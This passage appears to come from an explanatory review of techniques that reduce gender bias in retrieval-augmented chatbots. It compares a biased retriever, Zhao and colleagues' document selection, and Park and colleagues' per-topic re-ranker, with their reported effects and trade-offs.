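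This correction takes little compute, since a retriever with 109 million parameters balanced the answers of a language model with 405 billion. It works by making the retriever favor women, by 32 to 38 points for the Llama models. The same retriever would skew an ordinary page of search results toward women, so a company that uses one retriever for both its search page and its chatbot can't balance both this way. The right amount of correction also depends on the language model, so the company would have to measure it again after each upgrade.

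Zhao and colleagues choose which retrieved documents to pass on, without changing the retriever itself. They balance relevance against the lean that their formula predicts for the answers. This substantially reduced the lean in most of their tests.

Both methods apply one overall target to every question, which is a problem if a chatbot favors men on some topics and women on others. Park and colleagues therefore adjust the re-ranker separately for each topic. They give the language model one document at a time, record whom it names, and train the re-ranker to rank documents higher if they lead the model to name the underrepresented gender. This reduced the average gap by 51% on the training dataset and by 40% on another, without a loss of accuracy. The 51% reduction amounts to less than one percentage point because the gap was already small.
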